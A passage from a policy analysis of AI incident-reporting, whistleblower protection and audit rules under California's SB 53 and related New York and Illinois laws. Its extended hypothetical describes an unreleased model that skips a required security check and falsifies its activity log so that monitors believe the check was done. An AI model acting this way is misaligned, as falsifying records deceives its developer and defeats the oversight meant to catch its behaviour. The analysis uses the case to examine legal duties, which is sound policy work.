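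Sullivan didn't tell the commission. He arranged for Uber to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber's new management disclosed the breach a year later. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Uber paid the states $148 million.

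The first charge depended on an open federal investigation and the second on a crime committed by somebody else. Neither was for missing a notification deadline. An executive who hid an AI incident from the Federal Trade Commission during its current investigation of the industry could face the first charge. The second would be hard to apply if a model had broken into a system by itself, because there might be no human felon. An executive who hid the incident only from OES would probably face neither. SB 53's fines apply to companies, so without a federal investigation the person who decided to conceal an incident may face little personal risk.

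New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents resembles Europe's deadline for personal data breaches, in force since 2018. The European rule lets a company report late if it explains why, and supply information in stages. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 notifications a day in the year to January 2025. Companies do report under a short deadline, then, but the share of breaches they report is unknown because nobody can count the unreported ones.

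Fines for late reports have been modest. The Dutch regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. At Twitter, a flaw was found over Christmas 2018, but the person responsible for data protection didn't hear about it until 7 January. Twitter reported it the next day. Ireland's regulator still fined the company €450,000, deciding that it should have known by 3 January. Under rules like these, a delay in passing news along inside a company doesn't extend the deadline. A New York court could treat a developer the same way if its safety team knew about an incident for a week before telling the lawyers.

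Since 2017, New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses the new AI office, has required banks and insurers to report cyberattacks within 72 hours. In 2021 it fined a mortgage company $1.5 million over an unreported breach, which the department's examiners had found during a routine inspection. California has no equivalent inspectors for AI developers.

Disclosure alone may do only modest good. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared American states before and after they required companies to tell customers about breaches. The laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 per cent on average. This finding may not apply to AI incidents, because a customer can cancel a stolen card but can't do much about a model that deceived its developer.

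### Who uncovers corporate fraud?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed about 17 per cent. Industry regulators and the media each exposed about 13 per cent, auditors 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices such fraud, 7 per cent.

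These figures support protecting insiders, but other people exposed the great majority of the frauds, so insiders' reports aren't enough on their own. Some of those other people would struggle to expose misconduct in AI. Analysts and investors can spot fraud in published accounts, but there are no equivalent accounts of how a company tests its unreleased models. The share of misconduct that only employees can expose might therefore be higher in AI, though nobody has measured it.

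The study covers only frauds that came to light. In later work, the same researchers estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected. They based the estimate on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which brought extra scrutiny to its former clients. Neither study measures how many employees keep quiet.

Many employees also suffered for reporting. Among whistleblowers whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Those who fared badly may be more likely to go public, so the average risk could be lower. Even so, staying silent seems a sensible choice for many people.

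### Do rewards help?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared how often employees exposed fraud in health care and in other industries. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, and health companies do a lot of business with the government. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, and the number of cases was small, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

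*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides a better test. It uses court decisions that made rewards under the False Claims Act more attractive in some parts of the United States. Whistleblowers there filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated for longer and joined a larger share of cases. The larger share suggests that the extra complaints weren't mostly worthless.

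Since 2011 the SEC has paid whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. An agency that offers rewards needs enough staff to sort through the tips it receives. In the financial year ending that month, the SEC received almost 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 47 people.

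In 2014 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority advised against financial rewards for whistleblowers, saying there was no evidence that they increased the number or quality of reports. American research since then has weakened that claim. Another objection has held up better, which is that offering money to people who already feel a strong moral duty to report is unnecessary and sometimes makes them less willing. The evidence comes from *The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010), which asked more than 2,000 employees how they would respond to misconduct under various legal schemes. Many people who work on AI safety probably feel such a duty. But the survey measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do when their own job is at stake.

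Copying the SEC's reward formula into SB 53 would achieve very little, because the maximum fine for a single violation does not exceed the SEC's threshold for rewards. Without the threshold, the largest reward would be $300,000, about half a year's pay for an engineer on Anthropic's median package. Under the same formula, the European Union's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover could lead to a reward of $60 million to $180 million, but neither EU law nor the proposed federal AI whistleblower law offers rewards.

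Some evidence also supports reporting channels inside companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined nearly two million internal reports at more than a thousand American companies. Companies whose staff used the system more went on to face fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. Well-run companies may simply encourage more reports, so the system may not be the cause. Still, the finding is a reason for directors of AI companies to worry if their new anonymous channel receives no reports.

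## How do reporting, whistleblowing and penalties depend on one another?

SB 53 gives California no inspectors to check what happens inside AI companies, so the state depends on people who already work there. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act provides no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments. ARI expected enforcement to rely on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

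Suppose a large developer loses control of a model, the model injures a technician, and the company tells nobody. Without a reporting duty, its silence might break no law, and most employees who told the state would have little protection. Under SB 53, the silence becomes a violation after 15 days. California's general whistleblower law then protects any employee who reports that violation. Such reports make the Attorney General more likely to find out, and if he does, the company faces a fine.

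The ban on false statements works the same way for published safety claims. The Institute for Law & AI says the ban gives employees their first protected way to correct what companies say about their frameworks and incidents, though only by telling the authorities.

The chance that a company pays a fine is roughly the product of four chances: that an insider notices the violation, that the insider reports it, that the Attorney General sues, and that the suit succeeds. With made-up figures of 80, 25, 50 and 50 per cent, the result is 5 per cent, so a maximum fine of $1 million has an expected cost of $50,000. If a clearer definition of an incident made insiders twice as likely to report and raised the suit's chance of success to 90 per cent, the chance of a fine would rise to 18 per cent and the expected cost of the same maximum fine to $180,000.

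### Where the chain breaks

A narrow definition of a critical safety incident limits whistleblower protection as well as the company's duty to report. If an event falls outside the definition, the company doesn't break the law by not reporting it, so most employees have no violation to report under the general whistleblower law. Covered employees are still protected if they report the event as a danger, but only if the danger is catastrophic.

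A narrow official reading of the reporting threshold can have a similar effect. OES said in August 2026 that the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. An employee who now reports a similar event as a violation may have to explain why it was reasonable to disagree with OES. The later evidence of faked logs would help the employee, but the company's lawyers would quote OES's statement.

Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders can't compare them with what a company says in public. Suppose a developer tells OES about a serious incident in March, then publishes a system card in May that indicates there were no incidents. OES could read both documents, but SB 53 doesn't require it to compare them. The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking its framework in February 2026, worked from published documents and could not have checked them against a confidential report.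 Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports stay inside an agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting without getting most of the benefit.

A company can also weaken all three tools by looking less carefully for problems. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so it may never start for a company that never reads its agents' logs. Its staff have no alarming result to report, and its executives can truthfully say they know of no problem. Arnold and Llerena also point out that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than a less cooperative one.

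A framework that required a weekly review of the logs would limit this, because skipping the review would itself be a violation, but the company decides whether to include that requirement.

The fines also apply to few companies. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted one publicly known large frontier developer, OpenAI. There are probably more now, but the count shows that few companies could be certain to face all the rules when they took effect.

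### A model that falsifies its records

Suppose a large frontier developer in San Francisco uses an unreleased model to write software, and California has not yet amended SB 53. On 1 March 2027, an engineer who monitors the model finds that it has been skipping a required security check and falsely recording the check as done in its activity log, which the monitoring team relies on. Nobody has been hurt. A product designer who works with the model also sees the false entries.

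False logs deceive the developer and undermine its monitoring, and the model wasn't in a test designed to make it deceive anyone. The company's duty to report therefore depends on whether the incident shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

On 4 March the managers decide that it doesn't. They reason that the model hid a shortcut, and that nothing it did could have led to a disaster. The engineer disagrees, because a model that can fake its logs could hide something much worse, and the company relies on those logs to catch such behavior.

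The engineer's job almost certainly makes her a covered employee, while the designer's does not. Under the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, and the general whistleblower law, their positions change as follows:

| Date in 2027 | The company | The engineer | The designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Discovers the false logs. It has 15 days to report them if they are a critical safety incident | Can report a danger if she has reasonable cause to think it specific, substantial and catastrophic | Has no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law |
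| 17 March | Has missed the deadline, if the incident was reportable | Can also report the missed deadline | Can report the missed deadline |
| 22 March | Receives the engineer's complaint through its anonymous channel | Should get an update within a month | Can probably use the channel to report a violation |
| 10 May | Publishes a system card for a new model, saying that no serious safety incident has occurred this year | Can report the claim as misleading | Can report the claim as misleading |
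| 9 June | Shares the complaint with its directors at a quarterly meeting | Keeps the same protections | Keeps the same protections |
| 20 July | Repeats the claim to legislators | Can report the repeated claim | Can report the repeated claim |

Every report in the table must go to a recipient that the relevant law covers, and the person making it needs reasonable cause to believe it. (The anonymous channel itself requires only good faith.)

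The designer gains protection on 17 March because the company's silence may have become unlawful by then, even though the danger is the same as on 16 March. She would not gain it if SB 53 plainly excluded false logs that hurt nobody.

The engineer's position also improves. One faked security check may not be enough to suggest a specific and substantial danger. To report the missed deadline, she needs reasonable cause to believe only that the incident showed a material *increase* in catastrophic risk, which is easier to argue. She could also report the missed deadline to OES, but she couldn't safely tell OES about a danger that broke no law.

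OES might hear about the false logs even if the managers are right. Their discussion on 4 March was arguably an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the company would have to include such an assessment in its next summary for OES. A company could try to avoid this by keeping the discussion informal and claiming that it never made an assessment.

### Can the engineer and the company both be right?

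On 12 May the engineer tells the Attorney General that the company missed its deadline and published a misleading system card. The company may not punish her for the report if she had reasonable cause to believe her information showed a violation, even if a court later agrees with the managers. She doesn't have to prove that catastrophic risk had increased.

The company can rely on the good-faith exception for the system card. Two competent people could study the same logs and reach different conclusions about the risk, so the engineer could have reasonable cause even if the company's claim was honest and reasonable. In that case, she would be protected, and the company would pay no fine for the system card.

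But the exception doesn't cover the failure to report. If a court decided that the incident was reportable, the state could fine the company up to $1 million for not reporting it, even if the managers had been honest. The company's best defence would be that it had never "discovered" a critical safety incident, only false logs that it took for something less serious. Accepting this defence would in effect extend the good-faith exception to incident reports. A court probably shouldn't do that, because a company could then escape the duty to report by misjudging incidents in its own favour.

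The company would pay nothing if the court agreed with the managers about the risk and found the system card honest and reasonable, or if the Attorney General decided not to sue over such a close question. The engineer's report would still be protected. Whistleblower law has to cover reasonable mistakes, since few people would report anything if they had to be certain first. But an insider can do everything correctly, at considerable personal risk, without the company facing any consequence.

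The wording of the system card could change this. SB 53 doesn't use the term "serious safety incident", and an ordinary reader would probably think a model faking its security records was serious. The managers had decided only that the incident didn't meet a legal definition. If the system card had said that the company had identified no critical safety incidents as California law defines them, the managers' reading of the law would be a much better defence.

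### What changes when the directors know

The engineer's complaint makes the good-faith exception harder for the company to use, especially for its July statement. By then the directors have received a specialist's account of what the model did and why it matters. The company can reasonably repeat the claim only if it has a good answer to her complaint.

One employee's disagreement isn't enough to defeat the defence. In *Omnicare*, a case about opinions in statements to investors, the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes it is obeying the law. The Court said the company doesn't mislead investors merely by leaving out that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues approved. The managers would cite this example, but the engineer's job is to monitor the model, so her view should count for more than a junior lawyer's.

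The company's defence would depend largely on how it handled her complaint, and the monthly updates it sent her on the investigation are a record of that. If it told her in April, May and June that the matter was under review, it would struggle to explain how it could tell legislators in July that nothing serious had happened. If it had instead asked people who weren't involved in the original decision to examine the logs, and they had agreed with the managers and explained why, it would have a stronger defence than before she complained.

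The May system card is a harder case because the company had the complaint but its directors hadn't yet seen it. SB 53 doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. Even if the person who wrote the system card knew nothing about the logs, a court could find the claim unreasonable if nobody had asked the monitoring team before publishing it. Ireland's data protection regulator reasoned similarly when it fined Twitter for a delay that began inside the company.

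If the engineer accuses an officer of wrongdoing, the company can withhold her complaint from that officer. The officer might then approve a safety document without having read her complaint about it. The other directors should still receive the complaint and could block the document.

The Attorney General doesn't automatically see internal complaints, so he would have to learn about this one from the engineer or demand the company's records. If the company's lawyers ran the investigation, the company might claim that their findings were privileged. Courts generally don't let a company rely on its lawyers' advice to prove good faith while keeping the advice secret, so it would probably have to give up either the privilege or that part of its defence.

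### What Illinois's auditors will be able to see

Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and an auditor could find false logs without waiting for a complaint. The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed limits the audit to section 10, which includes the framework rules but not those on incident reports and whistleblowers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole act.

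An auditor therefore doesn't have to check whether a company reported every incident it should have, or whether it punished an engineer for complaining.

The requirement that a framework describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents partly closes this gap. If the false logs were discovered in 2028, an auditor checking compliance with that part of the framework could ask what the monitoring team found and who decided not to report it. If the framework required an independent review of such decisions and none took place, the auditor could list this as a material deviation.

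The company must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that it has published. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are sensible for a file that explains how to steal a model's weights, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a conclusion that the company disputes. Because the act refers to "materials" and doesn't mention interviews or testing the model, a company might argue that it can refuse both.

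The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, explain any deviations and describe the information it reviewed. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions and a summary, and send the redacted version to the state. Illinois officials can ask for access, but the act also allows redactions there. Its public-records exemption covers unredacted audit reports held by the state, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

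The company and its auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. But the company chooses its auditor and can choose a different one the next year, so the auditor is still under some pressure to stay on good terms with the company. METR's Rif Saurous described this pressure to California senators.

The Illinois act has no specific penalty for misleading an auditor, so the state would have to rely on its general ban on misleading statements. That ban should cover a lie to an auditor about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, subject to the good-faith exception, because it isn't limited to public statements. Accounting law is better on this point, since the Securities and Exchange Commission, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, forbids officers and directors of public companies to mislead the accountants who audit their financial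 statements.

A false-statement penalty is harder to apply when a company withholds a document, because withholding isn't a statement. But the state could argue that a company that kept important evidence from its auditor didn't have an audit "as required". Failing to have the required audit is a separate violation.

Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins, to find and fix problems early. That is good advice for a company that intends to fix them, but a company that doesn't could no longer claim that it didn't know about them, just as it couldn't after the engineer's complaint.

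### Why California's auditor laws do less

California's two new laws regulate AI auditors, but no developer has to hire one. AB 1405 (text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) requires auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency from 1 January 2029. It applies to audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so it should cover audits of SB 53 frameworks.

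A registered auditor may not evaluate its own work or assign someone who had a significant role in the matter at the audited company during the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The enacted version forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job only during the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating for a job the day after signing a favourable report.

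AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access. A developer and its auditor agree on access between themselves, and the auditor's report must describe any material gaps. But the report goes to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require the developer to publish it or send it to the state.

The act doesn't penalise a company for misleading its auditor either. The agency can investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the Attorney General, but it has no such powers over the companies they audit. SB 53's ban on misleading statements could cover some of these cases. If the developer in the example hid the false logs from an auditor and then announced that an independent audit had found its monitoring sound, there would be a strong case for fining it over the announcement.

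AB 1405 also protects the auditor's own employees, but only when they report that their firm has broken the auditing rules. A junior auditor who learns that a developer has hidden an incident is no better protected than an outside tester.

The other law, SB 813, covers auditors with proven expertise in AI risk, which it calls independent verification organisations. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designating them. They will have to report each year on their methods and any funding changes that affect their independence, but not on what they found at any company.

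Illinois will require audits a year before California starts to register auditors, and Illinois has no register of its own. The first compulsory audits will therefore depend heavily on the judgement of the companies that choose the auditors.

SB 53 is built on "trust but verify", but it gives OES only documents to read and no power to test a model or enter a company's offices. ARI is right that the act itself provides little verification. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write in their Carnegie Endowment report that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. Better auditors would help only if developers had to hire them and the state could read their findings.

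### Should a prompt, honest report escape a penalty?

In the example, the managers might reread the complaint on 20 April and decide that the false logs were reportable after all. Telling OES then would mean admitting that they were five weeks late, and the state could probably use the report against them. Under the made-up figures used earlier, they would face only a 5 per cent chance of a fine if they said nothing. The penalty therefore gives a company that has missed the deadline a reason to stay silent.

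A safe harbour, which exempts people from a penalty if they meet certain conditions, could remove that reason. California could waive the fine for a late report if the company missed the deadline by mistake, reported the incident before anyone else exposed it, and gave a full account. Aviation regulators offer pilots a similar exemption. A company that filed a misleading report would lose the waiver and could also face a fine for the false statement.

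Whistleblower protection could make the waiver more effective. If the waiver were no longer available once an employee had told the Attorney General, managers would have a reason to report first. Because employees' reports are confidential, managers couldn't safely wait to find out whether anyone had reported. American antitrust officials put similar pressure on price-fixing cartels by offering immunity from prosecution to the first member that confesses.

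The main risk is that companies would stop taking the deadline seriously. A developer might withhold an incident for months and report it only when a journalist started asking questions. The state could reduce this risk by limiting the waiver to, say, the first 60 days after the deadline and refusing it to any company that had used it recently. The waiver also shouldn't apply when someone is in imminent danger, since a late warning may be useless.

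Waiving $1 million may not be enough to persuade a large developer to report. The state could also promise not to use a prompt, honest report as evidence that the company had broken its framework, but remain free to prove the violation with other evidence. That would encourage fuller reports, but the state would give up more than aviation regulators do when they make the equivalent promise. Most of the other evidence about an AI incident is inside the company, so the state might know about a serious violation and be unable to prove it.

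Arnold and Llerena suggest combining and anonymising reports. That would suit minor events better than the false logs, because officials could investigate the logs only if they knew whose model was involved.

Legislators have also considered much broader protection. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an early version of the bill would have made developers immune from civil lawsuits over harm caused by models that an approved private body had certified. A later draft only presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and an injured person could try to disprove this. The final law provides only that an audit is relevant in a lawsuit over harm and doesn't decide the outcome.

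A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, offered developers a similar bargain. As introduced in February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would protect a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety and security requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

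Unlike a safe harbour for incident reports, these proposals would reward a developer for holding a certificate or publishing a document, even if it never reported an incident to officials. They would also make it harder for injured people to win compensation, and would discourage the lawsuits that force companies to hand over internal records. If the state waives only its own fine, injured people keep their right to sue.

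A narrow waiver for late reports seems worth trying, since California would give up very little money and might learn about incidents it would otherwise miss. The waiver should not excuse retaliation, so a company that reported on 20 April and fired the engineer the next day would still face her lawsuit. A report on 20 April would also have made the May system card much riskier to publish, because OES would already have had the company's own account of the false logs.
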